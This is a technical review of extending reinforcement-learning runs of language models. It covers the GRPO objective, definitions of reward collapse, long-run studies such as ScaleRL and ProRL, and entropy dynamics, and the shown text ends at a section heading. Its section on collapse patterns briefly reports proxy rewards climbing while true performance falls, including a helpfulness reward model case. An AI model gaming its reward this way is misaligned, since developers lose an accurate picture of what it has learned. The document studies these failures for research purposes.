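# Extending reinforcement-learning runs of language models beyond 100 to 200 steps: reward collapse, its early signs and its remedies

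## How a reinforcement-learning run works and what counts as collapse

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scorer rates the result, and the training software makes well-scored behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the answers the model writes, not example answers. For a mathematics problem, a short program can compare the final number with the known solution. For an open-ended request, the scorer is often a reward model, a second neural network that developers train on judgements about which of two answers is better.

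A training run repeats a cycle called a step hundreds or thousands of times. Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" because they treat it mathematically as a probability distribution over answers. Many published runs stop after 100 to 200 steps. Some longer runs keep improving for thousands of steps, while others lose nearly all their reward partway through.

### One step, with numbers

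Most of these runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, that needs less compute. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect from each point in an answer. GRPO drops that network and instead compares several answers to the same prompt.

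A step starts with sampling. The software draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes several answers to each, with enough randomness that the answers differ. One complete answer is a rollout; for an agent that uses tools, a whole episode of actions is one rollout. The scorer gives every rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$. The software then computes the rollout's advantage, meaning how much better it did than its group:

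$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts per prompt and std is the standard deviation. The last step, the update, changes the model's weights to make rollouts with positive advantage more probable and those with negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to one problem. Two are correct and earn a reward of 1, and six are wrong and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. A correct answer has a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65. When all eight answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing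 from the group.

Software does not always follow the formula exactly. Lambert's *Lecture 4*, part of a course on training models from human feedback, divides by $G$ in the standard deviation, but the accompanying code calls a library function that divides by $G-1$. In this example, that gives a standard deviation of 0.463 and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. The difference is harmless, but it can confuse anyone who checks a log by hand.

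Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout has the same advantage, so training reinforces a muddled line in a correct answer as strongly as the line that solved the problem.

### The GRPO objective

The update climbs the following objective, which *DeepSeekMath* gives in a slightly different notation:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+\dots+J_G}{G}\right],\qquad J_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \bar{\rho}_{i,t}\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big\}$$

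$$\bar{\rho}_{i,t}=\min\big\{\max\{\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon\},\,1+\varepsilon\big\}$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\rm old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\qquad D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}-\log\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}-1$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over prompts $q$ and over the groups of answers sampled for them.
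- $o_i$ is the $i$-th answer, $J_i$ its contribution to the objective, $|o_i|$ its length in tokens, $o_{i,t}$ its $t$-th token and $o_{i,<t}$ everything before that token.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy as it now stands, $\pi_{\theta_{\rm old}}$ the policy that wrote the answers, and $\pi_{\rm ref}$ a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before the run.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio: how probable the token is now, divided by how probable it was at sampling. $\bar{\rho}_{i,t}$ is the clipped ratio, the same number held between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$.
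- $\varepsilon$ sets the width of the clipping range, and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty, $D_{i,t}$.

Clipping stops a token from contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction. Suppose the policy wrote a token with probability 0.10 in a correct answer, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. Raising the token's probability increases the objective until the probability reaches 0.12. Beyond that, the clipped term is smaller than the unclipped term and is constant, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. For a token with the same initial probability in a wrong answer, this happens once the probability falls below 0.08. If the probability of the token in the correct answer has instead fallen to 0.05, the unclipped term is smaller and the update can still raise it. Clipping does not bound the ratio, because updates from other tokens can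 still move the probability beyond these limits.

Developers choose very different ranges. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, sets the lower and upper limits separately, usually at 0.2 below 1 and 0.28 above it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the Chinese lab DeepSeek's reasoning models, gives $\varepsilon = 10$ for one of its training stages. This sets the upper limit at 11 and leaves no effective lower limit, because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. According to the same report, a low value discards the gradient of many tokens, and a high one may destabilise training.

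The KL penalty is named after Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. $D_{i,t}$ is zero when the policy and the reference model give a token the same probability. It is 0.19 if the policy has doubled the token's probability and 0.31 if it has halved it. *DeepSeekMath* multiplied the penalty by 0.04, *DeepSeek-R1* by 0.001 in its main run, and *DAPO* left it out. *DAPO* also averages over all tokens in the group at once, rather than over each answer first. Lambert calculates that under the original formula, a token in a five-token answer counts twice as much as one in a ten-token answer.

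Training is on-policy when the software makes one update per batch of rollouts, because the policy being updated is the one that generated the answers. Every ratio is then 1, and clipping has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* used this setup. Developers often split a large batch into minibatches and update after each one. From the second update on, training is off-policy because the answers came from a slightly older model, and the ratios drift from 1. Some systems also sample and train at the same time on separate machines, which puts the sampling model one or more updates behind. Differences between the sampling and training programs can also move ratios away from 1, even when the weights are identical.

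One more quantity recurs in every discussion of collapse. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choice of next token is:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid q,o_{<t})\,\log\pi_\theta(v\mid q,o_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and training logs usually show the average over all positions. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one of the four has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. When entropy is near zero, the policy writes almost the same thing every time, so GRPO has few differences to compare.

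### Why step counts do not compare across papers

Papers differ in what they count as a step. Many count one round of sampling, scoring and updating, but *DeepSeek-R1* counts each minibatch update. Its main run, R1-Zero, sampled 8,192 answers per round and split them into 16 minibatches of 512, so each round counts as 16 steps and the 10,400 steps it reports are 650 rounds. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) also samples 8,192 answers per round, but it makes four updates from them and counts the whole round as one step.

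Batch sizes differ even more. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained Alibaba's open Qwen3.5-9B model for only 35 steps, but each step used 384 prompts with eight rollouts apiece. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) trained a model to pick sound evidence out of contaminated search results over 130 updates of eight or nine prompts each. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) used 128 mathematics prompts per step.

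| Run | Rollouts per reported step | Reported steps | Rollouts in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero; mathematics, code, logic) | 512 | 10,400 | 5.3 million |
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Qwen3-4B; mathematics) | 1,024 | 460 | 471,000 |
| *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Qwen3.5-9B) | 3,072 | 35 | 107,500 |
| *Selective Evidence Adoption* (search results) | 64 or 72 | 130 | 8,300 or 9,400 |

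The 35-step run saw more than eleven times as many rollouts as the 130-step runs.

Counting rollouts is not enough either, because the number of updates per batch also changes how training behaves. *RLEP* (2025) compared minibatches of 32 and 64 on the same sampled data, giving 16 and 8 updates per round respectively. The model learned faster at first with the smaller minibatches but reached higher accuracy with the larger ones. The paper's explanation is that minibatch size changes the share of samples affected by clipping, so it matters more than in supervised training.

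The learning rate, the factor that turns a gradient into a change of weights, also affects how much a model changes in a given number of steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which studies models that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly, describes four runs at a rate of $10^{-6}$ that lasted 94 to 421 steps. Their KL divergence from the reference model stayed near 0.0002, while in a successful run on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it grew from 0.013 to 0.084. The four runs changed the model too little to be evidence about long training.

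Many smaller studies also use LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices. LoRA runs usually use higher learning rates, and their settings vary widely too. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with LoRA at a rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained the same model with smaller LoRA matrices at a tenth of that rate, so 400 steps do not represent the same amount of learning in the two studies. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) notes that a method can seem to postpone collapse merely because it learns more slowly, so it is fairer to compare runs at the same training score.

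### Why so many runs stop at 100 to 200 steps

Runs are kept short mostly because of money. R1-Zero used 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, with each round of sampling taking roughly 18 minutes. For a much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, Lee and colleagues put 1,200 steps at about 48 GPU-hours, and they give cost as the reason they tried so few random seeds. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) used one 16 GB GPU and ran for sixty steps. It lists this as a limitation because the model might still find a shortcut with far longer training.

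A short run is reasonable when the effect under study appears early. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) used 100-step runs and extended one setup with Qwen2.5-1.5B to 300 steps as a check. Changing the answer format that the reward accepted cut the measured gain by about 90% at step 100 and by 88% at step 300. But the gain under a more lenient reading of the answers tripled between those steps, from 0.017 to 0.052, so training had not finished at step 100.

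Some learning curves flatten between 100 and 200 steps. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, training accuracy rose from 0.07 to 0.41 in fifty steps and levelled off between 0.50 and 0.54 after about 150. This result comes from one model, one dataset and one batch size. R1-Zero's accuracy, by contrast, jumped around its 512th round of sampling, when the developers doubled the permitted answer length.

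A run that passes step 200 can still collapse. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K with plain GRPO, eight rollouts per prompt, for 500 steps. Mean reward over each successive hundred steps was 0.840, 0.801, 0.809, 0.802 and then 0.075. The collapse began at step 412, so the run would have looked stable in a study that stopped at step 200 or even 400.

### Three patterns under one word

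Strictly speaking, reward collapse is a large, lasting fall in training reward or held-out accuracy, as in the run just described. Authors often use the term more loosely. *Headroom-Drift Replay* notes that terms differ between studies, and its list of late failures ranges from entropy collapse to reward hacking. At least three patterns should be distinguished, because each shows up in a different measurement.

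**Reward falls.** The policy stops producing answers that score, and the ordinary reward curve shows it.

**Reward stalls because exploration has stopped.** The policy keeps scoring about as well as before, but its rollouts have become too similar for it to find anything better. *Long-MDR* (2026), which studies agents that research questions across text and images, describes long episodes in which the agents keep making tool calls but repeat nearly identical searches. Because entropy normally falls as a policy improves, *Long-MDR* counts a run as collapsed only when a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a plateau in reward. Applying this rule still takes some judgement, because a policy that has learned all it can from the task looks much the same.

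**The proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.** The proxy reward is the score used in training, and the true reward is what the developers want, which they can only estimate with a check outside training. Such a run looks healthy on a chart of training reward alone. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training against a reward model for helpfulness, where the reward climbed while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

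A stall can also be an early stage of a fall. Jiang and colleagues suggest that in some of their runs rollouts first lost their variety, which left GRPO with less and less to compare, and reward then dropped abruptly.

### Two working definitions

Researchers need a threshold to report when a run collapsed. Jiang and colleagues mark a run as collapsed when training reward stays below 0.05 for ten consecutive steps. Lee and colleagues require both that the mean length of the model's reasoning falls below a task-dependent limit (500 tokens on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems) and that accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for at least 200 steps. They studied rewards that favour short answers, where models characteristically fail by cutting their reasoning to almost nothing.

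The two rules classify some real runs differently. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, a very small length penalty on wrong answers reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 88.8% before training to 65.8% at step 1,200, while answers shrank from 5,553 tokens to 901. They reasonably count that as collapse, but a policy that still solves two thirds of its problems would never come near a reward of 0.05. The GRPO run that failed at step 412 of 500 was also too short to meet a 200-step condition, however low its reward went.

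The 0.05 rule is easy to apply and dates the failure to within a few steps, but it detects only near-total loss and assumes a reward between 0 and 1. It could also be triggered at the start of a run on a hard task. The Qwen3-4B run in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* began at only 0.071. Lee and colleagues' rule detects partial damage and uses problems outside the training set, but it dates the onset only coarsely. Because they evaluated every 200 steps, two bad checkpoints in a row are enough, and the onset could lie anywhere in the interval before the first. Small choices also decide borderline cases. The run they present as stable fell from 88.6% at step 400 to 84.4% at the end, less than one point above the accuracy cutoff.

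*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) uses a third definition of collapse, for agents. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it dates the collapse to the first validation check after which the success rate stays at or below 6.5% for the rest of the run. This definition excludes temporary dips, but researchers can apply it only after the run ends.

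## What happens to reward as runs grow from hundreds to thousands of steps

Reward can keep rising for thousands of steps. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 7,400 steps. They trained Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, for 7,100 steps. Neither run collapsed. Both used ScaleRL, a recipe the researchers assembled from existing techniques after experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

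The study held out 1,000 problems from the training set and tested the model on them every 100 steps, with 16 answers per problem. The pass rate is the average share of correct answers. Each step was one gradient update, on 768 rollouts in most runs and 2,048 in the longest one.

### A curve that links reward to compute

The researchers found that the pass rate of a stable run follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

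$$R_C-R_0=(A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\rm mid}/C)^B}$$

- $R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours of training, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start.
- $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute.
- $C_{\rm mid}$ is the midpoint, the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain.
- $B$ is the efficiency. A higher value makes the curve steeper around the midpoint.

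For the 8B model with the larger batch, the fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, an efficiency of 1.70 and a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours. With these values, the model should have made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours (1/(1 + (10,909/50,000)^1.70) = 0.93). The same formula gives 98% by 100,000 GPU-hours. If the pass rate had started at 0.35 (a number chosen for illustration), it would be 0.624 at 50,000 GPU-hours and 0.638 at 100,000.

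The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then trained to 100,000, and the later results fell close to the prediction. This was a fairly easy test, since only about 5% of the gain was left to predict. For Scout, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and trained to 45,000, which was a slightly harder test because about 8% of the gain was left. Neither model got worse, which is the more impressive result.

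The predicted ceiling still depends on the choice of curve. When the researchers fitted a power law, the usual choice for pre-training, to the same first half of the 8B run, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. They also repeated one ScaleRL run three times, and the fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015, so they treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

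The formula can only rise, so it can't predict whether a longer run will collapse. It describes where a run is heading if the run stays stable. The fits also leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about 1,000 steps at the smaller batch size, because reward climbs almost in a straight line before it follows the curve. A 200-step run would end well within this early phase and have only two validation points.

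Early results can also favour the wrong settings. With 768 rollouts per step, ScaleRL reached its midpoint after 2,542 GPU-hours, but its ceiling was 0.610. The larger batch took four times as long to reach its midpoint but had a higher ceiling. Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens also delayed the midpoint, to 11,272 GPU-hours, and raised the ceiling, to 0.645. Runs with small batches also stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising.

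### Which recipes became unstable

Other recipes didn't get nearly as far. Khatri and colleagues began with a version of GRPO that had no KL penalty and used DAPO's unequal clipping limits. It became unstable beyond about 3,500 GPU-hours. Some variants lasted longer:

- about 5,000 GPU-hours with DAPO's upper clipping limit at 0.26 above 1;
- about 6,000 with higher numerical precision in the model's final layer;
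- about 7,000 with CISPO, a training objective that caps the importance ratio but keeps the gradient from every token.

A separate GRPO run with settings modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. At roughly 1.5 GPU-hours per step, these failures happened between 2,300 and 4,700 steps. The true step counts are probably lower, because steps take longer as answers get longer.

GSPO, which computes one importance ratio for a whole answer instead of one per token, reached a ceiling close to CISPO's. But several GSPO runs diverged partway through, with sudden drops in performance. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8B model, but Scout became unstable again after repeated restarts. The researchers looked for a bug in their code and didn't find one.

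Recipes also levelled off at different ceilings. In the early comparisons, DAPO's objective had a clearly lower ceiling than CISPO or GSPO. But when the researchers put DAPO's objective into the finished ScaleRL recipe, the ceiling was about the same as with CISPO, and only efficiency was lower, at 1.77 against 2.01. Most of ScaleRL's other components also had little effect on the ceiling when removed one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. So a component's effect in one recipe is weak evidence about its effect in another.

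The researchers watched for trouble by tracking the truncation rate, the share of answers that hit the length limit before finishing. With 768 rollouts per step, performance typically declined when the rate was 10–15%, and it did not recover without intervention. In the stable 8B runs the rate stayed below 5% for over 90% of training. With 2,048 rollouts it sometimes approached 7% without harm, and on Scout it stayed below 2%.

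The study's explanation is that truncated answers drop out of the update, which shrinks the effective batch. This cannot be the full explanation, because losing 15% of 768 rollouts leaves about 650, and the same study trained ScaleRL stably with batches of 512. Truncation may be a symptom as well as a cause, because a policy that has started to produce rambling answers will hit the length limit more often.

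### NVIDIA's 1.5B model: from 2,000 steps to over 3,000

NVIDIA's ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning) project tested long training on a much smaller model. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already reason step by step, on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used a batch size of 256, 16 rollouts per prompt, four updates per round and a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$.

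The average gains were 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from better formatting. The original model put its answers in a LaTeX box when the instructions asked for answer tags, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic, and training easily fixed the format.

The introduction to *Scaling Up RL* mentions stable training over "hundreds of thousands of steps", which can't be right if "step" means what it does in this report. The project used about 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs, or about 500 hours of running time, so 200,000 steps would have taken only nine seconds each. NVIDIA later described this model as the 2,000-step version.

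Nor was it one uninterrupted run. The researchers trained in eight stages and changed something whenever progress stopped:

| Stage | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Started with four task types, without instruction following | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Reset the reference model and the optimiser | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Added instruction following | Answers suddenly lengthened because the model repeated itself and failed to stop |
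| 4–5 | Penalised answers that did not end properly | Answers got somewhat shorter, then gains levelled off |
| 6–7 | Doubled the rollouts per prompt to 32, with two more resets | Scores and answer length rose |
| 8 | Doubled the context to 16,000 tokens and returned to 16 rollouts | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

When the researchers extended the first stage with the same settings, the model's score on Codeforces problems dropped sharply. The 2,000 steps of progress therefore depended on people watching the validation scores and intervening.

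Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) released a successor, ProRL v2, in August 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, the new model trained for more than 3,000 steps across five domains, beat the 2,000-step model overall and was still improving. The gain can't be attributed to the extra thousand steps alone, because ProRL v2 also normalised advantages differently and switched a penalty on long answers on and off during training. NVIDIA emphasises that ProRL v2 achieved these results with half the context length, 8,000 tokens against 16,000, but the earlier model also trained at about 8,000 tokens until its last stage.

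*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from the 3,000-step checkpoint. The model's mathematics performance soon plateaued and then declined with 16 rollouts per prompt, but it kept improving with 512.

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that when an update makes the sampled correct answers more probable, it can make correct answers that weren't sampled less probable. Larger groups of rollouts miss fewer correct answers. If the policy takes a certain approach 1% of the time, a group of 16 has an 85% chance of missing it, while a group of 512 has a 0.6% chance. They derive the effect for a single update on single tokens, so their derivation motivates the experiment but doesn't prove that this effect revived the model.

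In ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues varied the rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32, kept the total batch fixed and saw almost no change in the fitted curves. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result with 512 rollouts, which is sixteen times the top of their range. At least for this 1.5B model, the plateau at 3,000 steps was a limit of the settings, not of the model.

A much larger model has also gained from an extended run. The Allen Institute for AI trained its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs (about 113,000 GPU-hours) and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. Its score rose by more than 5 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, and by more than 20 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. The uneven gains suggest that extending a run can improve one skill much more than another.

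### Runs that broke within 500 steps

Other runs have failed far sooner. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K with six methods, and the GRPO run collapsed at step 412. All six used LoRA with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, a hundred times ScaleRL's.

The other five methods combine the reward with the token probabilities of a teacher, which is typically a copy of the model that sees extra information such as the correct solution. SDPO, in which the model learns from its own answers to a revised prompt, collapsed first, at step 50. An equal mixture of reward and teacher collapsed at step 221. GradNorm, which adjusts the mixture to balance the two gradients, collapsed at step 358, and RLSD, which uses the teacher only to scale updates, collapsed at step 362. M3-Select, the researchers' own method, ignores the teacher wherever the teacher's signal opposes the reward, and it was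 still stable at step 500.

Training reward barely indicated the order in which the methods would collapse. Between steps 201 and 300, RLSD averaged a reward of 0.871 and GradNorm 0.868, slightly ahead of M3-Select at 0.853 and well ahead of GRPO. These two methods had the highest reward but were the next to collapse, about fifty steps before GRPO.

With the same model, whether a method collapsed also depended on the task. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GRPO collapsed within 500 steps and the equal mixture did not. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the equal mixture collapsed, while GRPO finished with an average reward of 0.900. GRPO also avoided collapse on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

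Some direct evidence suggests that the learning rate matters. Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K with M3-Soft, a gentler version of M3-Select. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, two of three runs with different random seeds collapsed. Both runs at a lower rate, between $1\times10^{-5}$ and $2\times10^{-5}$, did not collapse. These are only five runs, but since the outcome at the higher rate varied between seeds, a single stable run at that rate could have been luck.

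A low learning rate does not always prevent collapse either. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, trained models to write long reports at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each whole report from 0 to 5. The run without a KL penalty collapsed around step 80. Adding the penalty prevented collapse, but the score plateaued at about 3.3.

Xu and colleagues attribute the instability to giving each report a single score, which penalises the good sections of a bad report along with the bad ones. When they scored each section separately, training stayed stable and the score reached about 4.3. People who ranked the finished reports without knowing which model wrote them also preferred this version. Their rankings are useful evidence because the same Gemini model judged reports in both training and evaluation. The section-level method reached its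 target in 300 steps, while whole-report training was still unstable after 450, but these counts are hard to compare because each section-level step covers less than a quarter as much text.

### Where runs broke

The table lists the failures whose timing is reasonably clear, then the longest stable run for comparison. ScaleRL's breaking points are in GPU-hours, with approximate conversions to steps.

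| Study | Method | Model and task | Batch size | Learning rate | Breaking point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | SDPO | Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 8 rollouts per prompt | $5\times10^{-5}$ (LoRA) | Step 50 |
| Xu and colleagues | GRPO, one score per report, no KL penalty | Qwen3 or Llama 3 (8B to 32B), long reports | 8, with 8 rollouts per prompt | $1\times10^{-6}$ | About step 80 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Equal mixture of reward and teacher | Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 8 rollouts per prompt | $5\times10^{-5}$ (LoRA) | Step 221 |
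| Jiang and colleagues | GradNorm | Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 1, with 8 rollouts per prompt | $5\times10^{-5}$ (LoRA) | Step 358 |
| Jiang and colleagues | RLSD | Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 8 rollouts per prompt | $5\times10^{-5}$ (LoRA) | Step 362 |
| Jiang and colleagues | GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 8 rollouts per prompt | $5\times10^{-5}$ (LoRA) | Step 412 |
| Khatri and colleagues | GRPO variant, no KL penalty | 8B model, mathematics | 768 rollouts | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3,500 GPU-hours (about 2,300 updates) |
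| Khatri and colleagues | GRPO with DeepSeek's settings | 8B model, mathematics | 768 rollouts | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 6,000 GPU-hours (about 4,000 updates) |
| Khatri and colleagues | ScaleRL | 8B model, mathematics | 2,048 rollouts | $5\times10^{-7}$ | None by step 7,400 |

The table shows that there is no single step at which all runs fail. Even with the same model, task and learning rate, the point of failure ranged from step 50 to step 412 depending on the method. The runs differ in too many ways to show which setting matters most, and the table can't give a failure rate because it includes only failures that researchers chose to publish.

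Healthy reward at step 200 is also a poor predictor of reward at step 400. In the GSM8K comparison, four of the five runs that collapsed did so after step 200. Those four had average rewards between 0.76 and 0.87 over steps 100 to 200, and three of them had collapsed by step 400.

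## Why entropy falls and when that matters

Entropy, the spread of the policy's next-token probabilities, usually falls quickly at the start of training. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters for 2,400 gradient updates. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 updates. By update 800, these shares had reached 94% and 93%. Each round of sampling supplied at least two updates, so most of the change came within the first 100 rounds.

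Later experiments show that accuracy gains depend only loosely on falling entropy, so training past step 200 may still be worthwhile.

### Why rewarding likely answers concentrates probability

A language model gives every possible token a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Averaged over many samples, a basic policy-gradient update changes the logit of option $a$ by

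$$\Delta z_a=\eta\,\pi(a)\,A(a)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi(a)$ the option's probability and $A(a)$ its advantage. The probability appears because the policy can only learn from what it samples, and it samples likely options more often.

Suppose the policy has three possible answers to a question, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the most likely one is correct. The mean reward is 0.7, so the correct answer has an advantage of +0.3 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.7 (ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation). With a learning rate of 1, the three logits change by +0.21, −0.14 and −0.07. The probabilities become 0.76, 0.15 and 0.08, and entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.70.

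If only the rarest answer is correct, the same calculation gives probabilities of 0.68, 0.20 and 0.11, and entropy rises from 0.80 to 0.83. This rise is about a third as large as the fall in the first case, because the policy rarely samples the correct answer.

The general rule is a covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together:

$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta z_a\big)=-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

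*CE-GPPO* (2025) sets out the derivation in four steps:

1. Approximate the change in entropy by adding up, over all options, the slope of entropy with respect to each logit times the change in that logit.
2. Work out the slope, which is $-\pi(a)\,(\log\pi(a)+H)$.
3. Insert the policy-gradient update for the change in the logit.
4. Combine them. The average of $\log\pi(a)$ is $-H$, so the sum is minus the covariance.

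For the three-answer example, the formula predicts a fall of 0.099 and a rise of 0.032. The exact changes are 0.102 and 0.032.

Entropy therefore falls whenever likely options tend to have high advantages. This is normal for a competent model, because the answers it favours are more often right. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout their training of Qwen2.5-7B and was larger on easy problems, where the model's confidence was better justified.

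Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, tested the first half of the formula on successive checkpoints from 11 runs. It predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases (95.5%), with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. But they used the observed logit changes as input, so the test is mostly a check on the approximation and doesn't explain why the logits changed.

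The second half is less certain because it assumes that training can adjust each logit separately, while in a real network every update changes shared weights. It also leaves out clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that the prediction conflicts with its experiments, in which clipping clearly affected entropy.

### The entropy law and its ceiling

Cui and colleagues found that accuracy and entropy followed a simple curve when nothing in the training held entropy up:

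$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

$R$ is accuracy on validation problems, $H$ is entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and dataset. At zero entropy, $e^{H}$ equals 1, so the highest accuracy on the curve is $b-a$.

With the illustrative values $a=0.1$ and $b=0.6$, accuracy is 0.418 at an entropy of 0.6 and 0.493 at an entropy of 0.07. The ceiling is 0.5, so once entropy has fallen to 0.07, further training can add less than one percentage point.

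A curve with two constants fit more than 200 data points. For the Qwen2.5 models, fitting the curve to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The curve relates accuracy to entropy, not time, so a forecast still requires the later entropy values or an assumption that entropy will reach zero. Replacing GRPO with either of two other algorithms did not change the curve, but changing the training data did.

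The law has held up poorly as a general limit. Cui and colleagues warned that it might not be universal, because other studies with different models or off-policy data had found different patterns. Results with their own remedies also contradicted it. One remedy kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did and still reached higher accuracy, whereas on a fixed curve higher entropy means lower accuracy.

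Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model must give up entropy to improve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and used an adjustable bonus to hold entropy near its starting value. In this experiment, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus, which had levelled off early.

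They also calculated rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy, on a scale from −1 to +1. If the law held generally, these would be strongly negative, but only LiveCodeBench, a programming test, had a strongly negative correlation, at −0.89. The others were 0.09 on MATH-500, 0.42 on AIME 2024 and 0.63 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The law describes many ordinary, uncorrected runs well, but the ceiling it predicts applies to that way of training, not to the model.

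### The two clipping limits push entropy in opposite directions

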